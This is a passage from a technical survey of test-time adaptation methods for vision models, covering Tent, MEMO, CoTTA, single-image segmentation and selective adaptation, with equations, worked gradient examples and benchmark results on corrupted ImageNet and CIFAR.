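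The statistics can come from images other than the ones being classified. Nado's group computed them from the first 500 images of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, with only a slight loss in performance. Schneider's group kept a running average as images arrived one at a time, and got results close to those from adapting to the full dataset. As long as fog lasts, a car could label each frame immediately using statistics from the frames before it.

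### Where new statistics do not help

The method corrects a shift that many inputs share. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, new statistics lowered the error only from 61.1 to 60.9 per cent, because no single mean and variance suited the whole batch. Without a shared shift, the method replaces accurate statistics with noisier ones. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original, it lowered the accuracy of Nado's ResNet-50 from 62.0 to 58.3 per cent.

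Networks trained on large, varied datasets may not benefit. Schneider and colleagues tested a large network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and recomputing its batch normalization statistics on test data raised its mean corruption error from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues saw a similar loss in a network trained with 300 million extra images, and suggest that those images already contained many patterns resembling the corruptions.

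Networks without batch normalisation have no stored means and variances to replace. In Schneider's tests, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation scored 72.4, which is better than the batch normalisation network before adaptation (76.7) but much worse than the same network after adaptation (62.2).

### Tent, step by step

Tent (short for "test entropy"), introduced by Wang and colleagues, combines new batch statistics with a gradient step. It requires only a model that is already trained for its task, outputs probabilities and is differentiable, so that a program can compute gradients through it.

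Wang and colleagues chose to minimise entropy because predictions with lower entropy were more often correct on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Their conference slides also report that entropy and the true loss rise together as corruption gets worse, with a rank correlation of 0.61 across test sets. That correlation is for a fixed model, but the method depends on whether lowering an adapting model's entropy also lowers its loss. For the adapting model, the rank correlation was 0.22, and in some cases entropy fell while the loss rose.

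For each batch of $B$ images, Tent proceeds as follows:

1. The images pass through the network. Each normalisation layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the batch and then applies its current scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$.
2. The network outputs class probabilities for every image. These are the predictions that Tent returns.
3. The program computes the entropy of each prediction and averages over the batch: $L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}H(p_b)$.
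4. It computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$, keeping all other weights fixed.
5. An optimiser changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by one step, and the next batch uses the new values.

The new statistics therefore help the current batch, while the gradient step normally helps only later batches. In *tent.py*, a copy of the published program extended to other kinds of normalisation, the main function computes the outputs, takes the optimiser step and then returns the outputs from before the step. So the first batch in a stream gets exactly the predictions that new statistics alone would give.

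Wang and colleagues restricted the update to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ because the weights are the method's only record of the source data, and large changes could destroy it. By Schneider's count, the batch normalisation layers hold about 53,000 of the 25.6 million adjustable parameters in a ResNet-50. When Wang's group used the entropy loss to update all the weights, the adapted model never outperformed the unadapted one. Updating only the last layer helped at first, but accuracy declined as the updates continued.

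### The entropy gradient

What a step does to one prediction follows from the gradient of the entropy. Let $z_i$ be the logit of class $i$, the score that the network gives the class before converting scores into probabilities. The softmax function makes the conversion:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j .$$

Raising one logit raises its own probability and lowers the others, so the derivative must follow all of them. *STAG* (2024), which proposes another online method, sets out the calculation. The derivatives it needs are

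$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i}=p_j(\delta_{ij}-p_i),\qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial p_j}=-(\log p_j+1),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}=-\sum_j(\log p_j+1)\,p_j(\delta_{ij}-p_i)
=-p_i(\log p_i+1)+p_i\sum_j p_j(\log p_j+1).$$

The last sum equals $1-H$, because the probabilities add up to 1. This leaves

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}=-p_i(\log p_i+H).$$

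Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 1.030, and the gradients are

$$\begin{aligned}
-0.5\,(-0.693+1.030)&\approx-0.168,\\
-0.3\,(-1.204+1.030)&\approx+0.052,\\
-0.2\,(-1.609+1.030)&\approx+0.116.
\end{aligned}$$

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, raising the leading class and lowering the other two. If a step of size 1 were applied directly to the logits, the probabilities would become about 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17.

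The formula doesn't use the true label. If the image belongs to the second class, the step has lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.30 to 0.27. Training with labels would have raised it sharply, because the cross-entropy loss has gradients of $0.5$, $-0.7$ and $0.2$ here.

More generally, a logit rises when $p_i>e^{-H}$, a threshold of 0.357 in the example. When there are many classes, several can exceed the threshold at once, but the logit of the most probable class always rises fastest. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) proves that a descent step on entropy also increases the largest probability. The gradient is zero when the prediction is uniform, because $\log p_i=-H$ for every class, and when the prediction is completely certain.

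### Why Tent relies on batches

With a single image, repeated steps only make the model certain of the class that was already leading, which Wang and colleagues call a trivial solution. They avoid it by minimising the average entropy of a batch over parameters that every image in the batch shares. The gradient for a single scale $\gamma$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_i\frac{\partial H(p_b)}{\partial z_{b,i}}\,\frac{\partial z_{b,i}}{\partial\gamma},$$

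where $z_{b,i}$ is the logit of class $i$ for image $b$. An adjustment that would make one image more certain but many others less so largely cancels out in the average.

Sharing parameters between images can change a label, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the only adjustable parameters are three offsets added to the class scores of every image. One image has the probabilities from the example, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another has 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The gradients for the second image are about +0.166, −0.333 and +0.166. Averaged with those for the first, they come to −0.001, −0.140 and +0.141. A step therefore leaves the first class's offset almost unchanged and raises the second's for both images, so the confident prediction for the second image moves the less certain prediction for the first towards the second class. This helps if both images show the second class and does harm otherwise.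 In Tent, the shared parameters lie inside the network, where one change can affect different images differently, but the gradients combine in the same way.

Sharing parameters across the batch does not fully remove the trivial solution. A model that assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty also has zero entropy, and Tent lacks the diversity term that SHOT uses to discourage this. Tent avoids that solution because it starts from a reasonable model, adapts on a varied batch, and adjusts a small set of parameters in a limited number of small steps.

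### Results online and offline

Tent's error on ImageNet-C, averaged over corruptions and severities, was 44.0 per cent with online adaptation and 42.3 per cent offline, compared with 49.9 per cent when only the normalization statistics were adapted. The best earlier result from robust training without outside images was 50.2 per cent, by a network trained on adversarial noise (noise chosen to mislead it). Tent beat that network on every corruption except the noise types.

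In the offline setting, Wang's group updated the model on the whole test set and then predicted labels for all the images again. In the online setting, the model had barely begun to adapt when it classified the early images. The difference of 1.7 points is small because each ImageNet-C test set has 50,000 images, or about 780 batches of 64, so the early batches have little effect on the average.

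The gap was wider on digits. Wang and colleagues adapted a model trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, to the handwritten digits of MNIST. Its error was 18.2 per cent before adaptation. One pass lowered it to 12.5 per cent online, where the model must classify digits as they arrive, and to 10.0 per cent offline. With 100 passes offline, the error fell to 6.5 per cent.

The CIFAR results also come from offline adaptation, at severity 5:

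| Method | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| Test-time training | 17.5 | 45.0 |
| Joint training on source and target data, better of two methods | 16.7 | 38.9 |
| Batch statistics only | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| Pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold | 15.7 | 41.2 |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 |

Tent did better than methods with access to the source data. It lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C by 26.5 points, but 23.5 of those came from recomputing the batch statistics on the test data. Entropy minimisation contributed the other 3.0 points, and 5.3 points on CIFAR-100-C. To judge Tent's loss fairly, it should therefore be compared with a model that updates only the batch statistics, rather than with the unadapted model.

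The gradient step has its own effect. When Wang's group plotted features of noisy images, new statistics moved them back towards the features of clean images, while Tent moved them further from the clean features but closer to those of a model trained on the target labels. After adapting to one set of corrupted images, Tent also did about as well on an unseen set with the same corruptions as when it adapted to that set directly.

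Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran both methods online on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, using batches of 200 images and a fresh source model for each combination. New statistics raised average accuracy by 12.2 points, and Tent raised it by 13.3. Each method harmed accuracy in six or seven combinations. Nearly all of these were mild, such as light fog or slight changes of brightness, and the source model was already at least 90 per cent accurate on them.

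### When entropy points the wrong way

Wang and colleagues also reported a failure. When they reversed the digit experiment, adapting a model trained on handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent. A method that trained on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together reached an error of 38.7 per cent, so the target images contained useful information that Tent did not use.

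This may be partly because each gradient step strengthens the leading class, which is usually the wrong one if a model misclassifies seven images in ten. But initial errors don't always prevent adaptation. In one experiment, *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) used test sets containing only images that the model had initially misclassified, and entropy minimisation still worked about as well as usual. The paper's explanation is that, in the early steps, images with similar features group together near the average features of a class in the training data, and an image can change its label by following its group. After many steps, the groups drift away from the training features and accuracy falls.

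On this account, the starting error matters less than whether images of the same class still lie near one another. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, found that a shift can merge the groups of different classes before adaptation starts, and the updates then reinforce the wrong groupings. This may have happened with the house numbers, though neither paper tested that case.

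Tent has also proved less reliable on networks without batch normalisation, where new batch statistics can't supplement the gradient step. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that Tent raised accuracy by 18.0 points on a vision transformer with layer normalisation and lowered it by 5.5 on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied Tent to CLIP on CIFAR-10-C, treating each corruption as a separate stream. Average accuracy rose only from 61.1 to 63.5 per cent, and results varied widely between corruptions. Accuracy rose from 84.4 to 91.3 per cent on images with altered brightness but fell from 37.9 to 16.2 per cent on images with Gaussian noise.

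### Assumptions in the experiments

The Tent experiments used shuffled test images. Schneider and colleagues also advised users to shuffle, contrary to the usual practice at test time, so that the normalization statistics would average over classes. The CIFAR test sets contain equal numbers of each class, so a shuffled batch of 128 images from CIFAR-10-C has about 13 from each class. Neighbouring frames from a car's camera lack this balance, which biases the gradient as well as the statistics.

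The corruption experiments also presented one corruption at one severity at a time. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) includes this in its definition of the online setting, in which the model returns to its source weights after adapting to each domain. Tent cannot detect where a domain ends, and when corruptions follow one another without a reset, it carries over what it learned from the previous one.

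Finally, the batches were large. Wang and Luo's group tested eight methods on a vision transformer and concluded that many online methods depend on large batches for their results. Guha Majumdar and Saha tried batches of 32, 128 and 512. New statistics worked better as the batches grew, but Tent's accuracy did not rise steadily. A likely reason is that larger batches give better statistics and less noisy gradients but allow far fewer update steps. A set of 10,000 images makes about 313 batches of 32 but only 20 of 512.

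## Adapting to one input and then resetting, 2020–2022

Tent needs batches because, with a single prediction, its loss mostly makes the model more confident in the class it already predicts. Wang and colleagues ended the Tent paper by asking whether a general loss could adapt a model to one input at a time. Test-time training could do this, but only if source training included a suitable extra task. In *MEMO*, Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) proposed a loss that works with models trained in the usual way.

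Their setting is stricter than Tent's. A trained model receives one input and must predict its label immediately. It then returns to its source weights, so nothing it learned from that input can affect the next prediction. The model must meet the same requirements as in Tent. The setting suits an online service that labels photographs from unrelated users, since one user's blurred picture gives little information about the next user's. It suits a car in fog less well, because the car would have to adapt again in every frame.

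### Batch normalisation with one image

The formula that Schneider and colleagues used to mix source and test statistics also works with one image, whose many positions are enough to give each feature a mean and a variance. It then becomes

$$\bar\nu=\frac{N}{N+1}\,\nu_s+\frac{1}{N+1}\,\nu_t ,$$

where $\nu$ stands for either the mean or the variance, and $N$ is the number of images that the source statistics count as. With $N=16$, the test image gets a weight of 1/17. If a feature has a mean of 2 in clear weather and 1 in a foggy image, the layer uses about 1.94. The correction is small, but every normalisation layer applies it.

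Schneider's group also analysed how the best $N$ depends on the shift, using a simplified model in which each image contributes one independent value. For one image, the expected squared error of the mixed mean is

$$\frac{N^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+\sigma_t^2}{(N+1)^2}.$$

The term with $(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$ comes from using outdated source statistics, and the term with $\sigma_t^2$ comes from the noise in a single image. The error is smallest at $N=\sigma_t^2/(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$, so $N=16$ is best when the mean has shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation. When the shift is larger, the test image should get more weight. Schneider and colleagues recommend values of $N$ between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. Zhang and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 on corruptions outside the main test, and 16 worked best.

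### How MEMO works

MEMO, short for "marginal entropy minimization with one test point", begins by making $B$ altered copies of the image, with $B$ set to 64 for ResNet-50. The copies come from AugMix, which applies random chains of simple image operations and blends the results. AugMix leaves out operations that resemble the benchmark corruptions, so the copies aren't made with the same kinds of corruption used in the test.

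The model predicts class probabilities $p_i$ for each copy, and the program computes the entropy of their average:

$$L_{\mathrm{MEMO}}=H(\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i .$$

MEMO takes one gradient step on this loss, updating all the weights, not only the normalisation parameters. The adapted model classifies the original image, and MEMO then restores the source weights. In networks with batch normalisation, MEMO normally also uses the single-image statistics.

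Tent's loss, applied to the same copies, would be the average entropy of their predictions, $\frac{1}{B}\sum_i H(p_i)$. Suppose there are two classes and two copies, and the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for one copy and (0.1, 0.9) for the other. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the average entropy is also 0.325. But the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693, the highest possible with two classes. If the model became completely certain of both conflicting answers, the average entropy would fall to zero, but MEMO's loss, the entropy of the average prediction, would stay at 0.693 because the two predictions still disagree.

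Zhang and colleagues write that their loss cannot easily be separated into a part for confidence and a part for agreement. A standard identity does, however, split it exactly:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far each prediction is from the average. In the example, the disagreement is 0.368, the difference between 0.693 and 0.325.

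At a tie like this one, the gradient of MEMO's loss is zero, so a step changes nothing. Suppose a third copy also gets (0.9, 0.1). The average becomes (0.63, 0.37), and a step applied directly to the class scores would move all three predictions towards the first class, including the one that favoured the second. Minimising the average of the three separate entropies would make that prediction more certain of the second class. MEMO thus moves predictions towards the class with the highest average probability, which strengthens an error if the copies' predictions mostly favour the wrong class.

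### MEMO and Tent on the same benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 artistic renderings of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 as mean corruption error on ImageNet-C and percentage error on the other two. Lower is better for both measures.

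| Method | Test images available | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 |
| Averaged predictions on altered copies, weights fixed | 1 | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 |
| Single-image statistics | 1 | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 |
| Batch statistics | 256 | 61.6 | 59.7 | 99.8 |
| Tent, episodic | 64 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 99.7 |
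| Tent, online | 64, plus what it learned from earlier batches | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 |

MEMO lowered the ImageNet-C score by 6.8 points, but 5.3 of those came from the single-image statistics. Its gradient step contributed more on ImageNet-R, where it accounted for 2.3 of the 5.1 points gained.

The two versions of Tent differ only in whether they keep their updated weights from one batch to the next. Keeping them improved the ImageNet-C score by 10.3 points, which shows how much a model can gain from accumulating updates when each corruption lasts for 50,000 images. Taking one step and then resetting seems to have contributed little. Episodic Tent, which resets after each batch, scored 64.7 (lower is better) with batches of 64, hardly better than the 65.0 that Schneider's group had reached with batches of eight by changing only the normalisation statistics.

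The comparison with MEMO is uneven, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Tent can use 64 images at once and batch normalisation 256, while MEMO must classify each image before receiving another. Online Tent also benefits from every earlier batch. MEMO has advantages too. It uses far more computation per image, and Zhang's group tuned it on four extra corruptions but used Tent's published settings for the ResNet-50 models.

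The ranking also depends on the network. On RVT*-small, a vision transformer designed for robustness, MEMO lowered the ImageNet-C score from 49.4 to 40.6. Batch statistics reached 44.3 and online Tent 46.8, even though both had more images. Zhang and colleagues tried other optimisers and settings for Tent on this network, but most worsened its score.

Adapting to a batch doesn't help on ImageNet-A, because its photographs are hard for different reasons and share no defect to correct. On RVT*-small, batch statistics raised the error from 73.9 to 78.3 per cent and online Tent raised it to 82.1, while MEMO lowered it to 69.8. Averaging the predictions on the altered copies did slightly better, at 68.9. For a larger network pretrained on billions of Instagram images, MEMO lowered the error from 54.9 to 43.2 per cent, compared with 49.1 for averaging. Single-image statistics raised this network's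 error to 58.9 per cent, so Zhang's group left them out of MEMO for this network.

### How much the copies and the loss contribute

The choice between the two entropies made less difference in these experiments than the worked example suggests. On RVT*-small, minimising the average entropy of the copies gave 41.2 on ImageNet-C, slightly worse than MEMO's 40.6, and was 0.1 points better than MEMO on ImageNet-A. The copies mattered more. Without them, the two losses are identical and the method becomes Tent on a batch of one. That version scored 47.9 on ImageNet-C, almost the same as the 48.0 from single-image statistics alone.

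Zhang and colleagues also tested a loss intended to reward agreement but not confidence, the cross-entropy between each pair of predictions. On CIFAR-10-C it gave an average error of 20.0 per cent, against 19.6 for MEMO. The test does not isolate agreement, though, because the cross-entropy between two identical predictions equals their entropy, so once the predictions agree, the loss still falls as they become more confident.

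On the small images of CIFAR-10-C, much of MEMO's gain required no adaptation. Averaging predictions over augmented copies of each image lowered the unadapted network's error from 22.5 to 19.9 per cent, close to MEMO's 19.6 and better than the 21.5 per cent of test-time training with resets. MEMO also made some results worse, raising the unadapted network's error on images with defocus blur at severity 5 from 24.1 to 26.4 per cent.

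### The price of independence

With a reset after every input, a prediction does not depend on the order of the stream or on neighbouring inputs. A batch full of pedestrians cannot distort the normalisation statistics, and the service does not need to detect a change from fog to night. A bad update affects at most one prediction. The service can also process images in parallel, since no image depends on weights adapted to another.

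MEMO takes a lot of computation. With ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues measured about 0.025 seconds per image for single-image statistics and 0.97 seconds for MEMO with 64 copies. Producing the copies took most of that time because the program made them one after another. With four copies, MEMO took 0.10 seconds and still gave a significant improvement on ImageNet-R. A camera running at thirty frames a second allows 0.033 seconds per frame, so even the four-copy version would fall behind on their hardware.

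Resetting also discards what the model learned from earlier inputs, so it starts its thousandth foggy image with the same weights as its first. Removing the reset did not solve this, because in preliminary trials MEMO tended to collapse and give every input the same label when its weights were kept.

### Single images in segmentation

One image provides much more evidence when the task is to label every pixel, because a segmentation network makes thousands of predictions per image with the same weights. Entropy minimisation can use these predictions much like a batch. In the Tent paper, Wang and colleagues took a network trained on street scenes from a video game and adapted it to individual Cityscapes photographs, taking ten steps on each and then resetting. The overlap score rose from 28.8 to 36.4 per cent, slightly above the 35.8 per cent they obtained by adapting offline to the whole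 dataset.

Janouskova, Shor and colleagues (2024) studied this setting more systematically in *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation for Segmentation*. They argue that resetting is safe where rules forbid a model from retaining anything from the data it processes in use. Resetting also makes methods easier to compare, because the order of the images cannot affect the scores. They tested six methods that do not depend on batch normalisation, allowing up to ten steps per image.

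Janouskova and colleagues found that cross-entropy, the usual loss for pseudo-labels, works poorly on single images. It adds up the errors of all pixels, so road and sky can outweigh a distant pedestrian. They replaced it with a loss based on intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and target regions divided by the total area they cover. This loss scores each class separately, so small objects count for more. On corrupted images from the video game, adapting with pseudo-labels raised the average score per image from 35.2 per cent to 35.6 with cross-entropy and to 37.2 with the intersection-over-union loss.

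One of the study's two new methods uses a second network to correct the predicted label map. This network first learns to turn damaged maps into clean ones. At each step during testing, the segmentation network trains on the corrected version of its current map. The method reached 38.7 per cent on the same corrupted images, but preparing the second network requires source data.

No method was best everywhere. On Cityscapes and the four weather and night conditions of ACDC, the best method improved the average score per image by 1.5 to 4.1 points. Pseudo-labels were best on three of these test sets and map correction on two. Under the standard score, which pools the pixels of all images, a third method was often best. The best settings also changed with the type and severity of corruption, and methods that helped with mild corruption often did harm when it was severe.

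The methods also helped different images. On the driving data, entropy minimisation improved images that the network already segmented fairly well and worsened those with low initial scores, which were the images map correction helped most. Choosing the best method for each image worked much better than using any single method throughout. That choice requires the true labels, but Janouskova and colleagues found that the entropy of the initial prediction showed similar patterns, and suggest using it to choose a method or its settings.

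### Deciding whether to adapt at all

Because the model is reset after each input, adaptation can be skipped for one input without affecting the next. Zhang and colleagues tried adapting only when the entropy of the averaged prediction exceeded half its maximum. This was slightly less accurate on their validation data than adapting to every image, but they recommended further work on the idea as a way to save time.

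Much of that work uses CLIP. *Test-time prompt tuning* adjusts CLIP's text prompt separately for each image, using MEMO's loss. It averages only over the altered copies of the image on which CLIP is most confident (*Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, 2025). In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2026), Jiang, Liang and colleagues compared CLIP's predictions before and after this procedure and found that, on ImageNet and several other datasets, more than 90 per cent of adaptations either made no difference to whether the answer was correct or turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

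Jiang's group therefore adapt only when the copies disagree. Their score counts how many of the confident copies receive the same label as the original image, giving more weight to those with similar probabilities. If agreement is high, they keep CLIP's original prediction. Skipping adaptation for 85 per cent of ImageNet images cut the running time from 7.76 to 2.55 hours, while accuracy rose from 68.88 to 69.03 per cent. The time cannot fall much further, because CLIP must still process 64 versions of every image to measure agreement, and that alone took 1.65 hours.

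Agreement distinguished useful adaptations from the rest far better than CLIP's confidence did, scoring 91 against 64 on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation. But the score groups harmful adaptations with the many that change nothing, so a high score may mainly reflect how well agreement predicts whether the label will change, which is easier than predicting whether the change will be an improvement.

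In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a segmentation network to 230 heart scans from a different manufacturer's machines, resetting it after each case. The average Dice score, a measure of overlap with the true region, hardly changed, but 58.7 per cent of cases got worse, by 0.005 on average, while the rest improved by 0.007. MEMO did worse than the unadapted network on these scans, with a Dice score of 0.841 compared with 0.849.

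In the method from Wang and Li's group, the network takes one adaptation step, and the program compares its new segmentation with the original. Many scattered changes, or a large changed area, suggest that adaptation is going wrong. Depending on the comparison, the program restores the original prediction, allows limited adaptation or allows more. On the heart scans, this reduced the share of cases made worse from 58.7 to 20.0 per cent, but it also reduced the share that improved from 41.3 to 23.5 per cent. The average Dice score stayed the same as the source model's.

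The group acknowledge that never adapting would have matched that average without harming any case, but they argue that a hospital cannot know in advance which sets of scans will benefit. On prostate scans, however, taking one adaptation step on every case raised the Dice score from 0.738 to 0.752, while their rule raised it only to 0.739. None of the signals they tested reliably predicted whether a case's overall Dice score would fall, but the signals were better at predicting how much of the changed area would become less accurate.

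The method also needs labelled scans to set its thresholds. Its best result, a 90 per cent reduction in the harmful share of the changed area, came from heart scans that the researchers had used while designing it. They consider the reductions of 39 and 42 per cent on two prostate datasets a fairer estimate. On the dataset they had not used in the design, choosing cases at random at the same rate worked about as well.

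A few labels from the target data make the decision easier, but fully test-time adaptation does not allow them. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) requested three labels per batch and used them to choose one prediction rule for the whole batch. In one test on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, always switching to a rule that used horizontally flipped images lowered accuracy by 5.80 points. Switching only when that rule made fewer errors on the labelled images raised accuracy on the remaining images by 1.79 points.

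## Changing conditions without resets, 2022

In the Tent experiments, adaptation started from a fresh copy of the source model for each corruption. In 2022, Wang and Fink's group defined continual test-time adaptation, a setting without these resets, and proposed CoTTA, a method for it.

The setting requires only an ordinary trained model and the current inputs, as in fully test-time adaptation. Conditions can change without notice, either gradually, as weather often does, or suddenly, as when a car leaves a tunnel and daylight overexposes its camera.

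To test this, Wang and Fink's group ran the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C one after another at severity 5, from Gaussian noise to JPEG compression. Maharana and colleagues describe batches of 200 as a common choice for these datasets. At that size, a model is updated 50 times per corruption and 750 times in all. The model is scored on the predictions it makes as the images arrive, so a bad update early in the sequence can raise the error on every later corruption.

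### The effect of resetting

The table gives the error averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Batch statistics only | 20.4 | 35.4 |
| Pseudo-labels | 19.8 | 46.2 |
| Tent, reset at each change | 18.6 | not reported |
| Tent, never reset | 20.7 | 60.9 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 32.5 |

The two Tent runs on CIFAR-10-C differ only in whether the experimenters restored the source weights at each change, so resetting improved the result by 2.1 points. With resets, Tent's gradient steps improved on batch statistics alone by 1.8 points, but without resets they made the result slightly worse.

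Resetting increased the error on some corruptions. After adapting to Gaussian noise, the model that kept its weights made fewer errors on shot noise (20.6 per cent, against 23.5 with a reset) and impulse noise (28.6 against 33.0). What it had learned from the first kind of noise evidently helped with the next two. The advantage disappeared when the corruption changed from noise to defocus blur. On contrast, the twelfth corruption in the sequence, the error was 20.3 per cent without resets and 12.1 with them. Reliably detecting a change in conditions would therefore not be enough to decide whether to reset, because that also depends on how similar the new condition is to the old one.

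On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error climbed from 37.2 per cent on the first corruption, Gaussian noise, to 90.4 on the last, where guessing among 100 classes would give 99. Batch statistics gave 42.1 per cent on the first corruption, 4.9 points worse than Tent, and 41.2 on the last, so the later corruptions are not harder in themselves. On brightness, the easiest corruption for batch statistics at 26.5 per cent, Tent's error was 70.4 per cent. Wang and Fink's group report no run with resets on this dataset, so the experiment does not measure how much resets would have reduced the error.

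Tent also did badly when conditions changed gradually. In another CIFAR-10-C experiment, each corruption rose from severity 1 to 5 and fell back to 1 before the next began. Averaged over ten random orders, the error was 24.8 per cent without adaptation, 13.7 with batch statistics, 30.7 with Tent and 10.4 with CoTTA. Tent's error may have been so high because each corruption now passed through nine stages, which probably meant many more updates.

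### Error accumulation and forgetting

Wang et al. attribute Tent's decline to two processes. The first is error accumulation, in which the model trains on its own wrong predictions. For example, a road-scene model in fog might mistake a distant pedestrian for a post and train on that label. It then becomes more likely to repeat the mistake and train on more wrong labels. Errors can accumulate this way even if the fog never changes.

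Forgetting is a loss of abilities that the source model had, and it can happen even when the training signal is correct. Even if a model labelled every foggy image correctly, training on those labels could fit its features so closely to fog that it did worse in clear weather. In ordinary continual learning, where a model learns a series of labelled tasks, forgetting means losing skill at earlier tasks. Maharana and colleagues point out that most continual test-time methods are designed to preserve the source model's general abilities, with less emphasis on keeping what the model learned from earlier test conditions.

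Error accumulation and forgetting reinforce each other, because a model that has forgotten useful features makes worse labels, and training on those labels damages more features. Better labels reduce error accumulation, while keeping the weights close to their source values limits forgetting.

Either process can raise the error on the current corruption, so we can't tell from that error which one is responsible. Testing the adapted model on source images measures forgetting more directly. *AcTTA* (2026) argues that researchers should report forgetting separately, because most measure success only by accuracy on the target data.

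### How CoTTA works

CoTTA keeps two adapting copies of the network. The student learns by gradient descent, and the teacher, which changes more slowly, supplies the labels and makes the final predictions. With $q_c$ for the teacher's probability of class $c$ and $p_c$ for the student's, the student minimises the cross-entropy

$$L=-\sum_c q_c\log p_c .$$

The teacher's weights $\theta'$ then move a small part of the way towards the student's weights $\theta$:

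$$\theta'_{t+1}=\alpha\,\theta'_t+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}.$$

Maharana and colleagues give 0.999 as the usual value of $\alpha$. The teacher is then an average over many past versions of the student, so one bad update changes it very little. After the 750 updates of a CIFAR sequence, the source weights still make up $0.999^{750}$, or about 47 per cent, of that average.

Unlike entropy minimisation, this loss does not inherently push predictions towards certainty. For a fixed teacher prediction, the gradient for the student's score of class $i$ is $p_i-q_i$, where $p_i$ is the student's probability for that class and $q_i$ is the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the student has drifted to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The gradients are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, so a descent step lowers the score of the student's leading class, whereas Tent would raise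 it. The student can still learn a wrong label if the teacher is wrong.

CoTTA improves the teacher's labels when the input seems far from the source data. It measures this by the confidence of the unchanged source model $f_{\theta_0}$, which it keeps in memory as a third set of weights:

$$q=\begin{cases}f_{\theta'_t}(x_t) & \text{if the confidence of } f_{\theta_0}(x_t)\ge p_{\mathrm{th}},\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_{\theta'_t}\big(\mathrm{aug}_i(x_t)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

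Here $p_{\mathrm{th}}$ is a confidence threshold and $\mathrm{aug}_i$ makes a randomly altered copy of the input. The CIFAR experiments use 32 copies. Wang, Fink and colleagues do not alter confident inputs because doing so sometimes lowered accuracy. Their alterations include Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur, which resemble some of the test corruptions, whereas MEMO excludes such operations.

After each update, CoTTA also returns a random selection of the student's weights to their source values. For each weight it draws a number $m$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and sets

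$$\theta_{t+1}\leftarrow m\,\theta_0+(1-m)\,\theta_{t+1}.$$

With $p=0.01$, the share of weights that CoTTA has never restored after $n$ updates is $0.99^n$, or about 61 per cent after 50 updates and 37 per cent after 100. After 750 updates, about one weight in 1,900 has never been restored. Restored weights start changing again at the next step, so the student as a whole never returns to the source model.

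The effect is to limit how far the student can drift. Suppose that every update pushes a weight the same distance $\delta$ in the same direction. Without restoration, the weight is $n\delta$ from its source value after $n$ updates. With restoration, its expected distance $d$ follows

$$d_{n+1}=(1-p)(d_n+\delta),$$

which levels off at $\delta(1-p)/p$, or $99\delta$. A typical weight therefore holds about 100 updates' worth of learning, equivalent to two corruptions in the CIFAR test.

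### What each part contributes

Wang and Fink's group added CoTTA's parts one at a time on CIFAR-10-C. The error fell from 20.7 per cent for Tent without resets to 18.3 with the averaged teacher, 17.4 with augmentation as well, and 16.2 with random restoration. The first step also changed which parameters were trained, since Tent adjusts only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers while CoTTA trains all the weights, so the experiment does not establish that averaging alone caused the 2.4-point drop.

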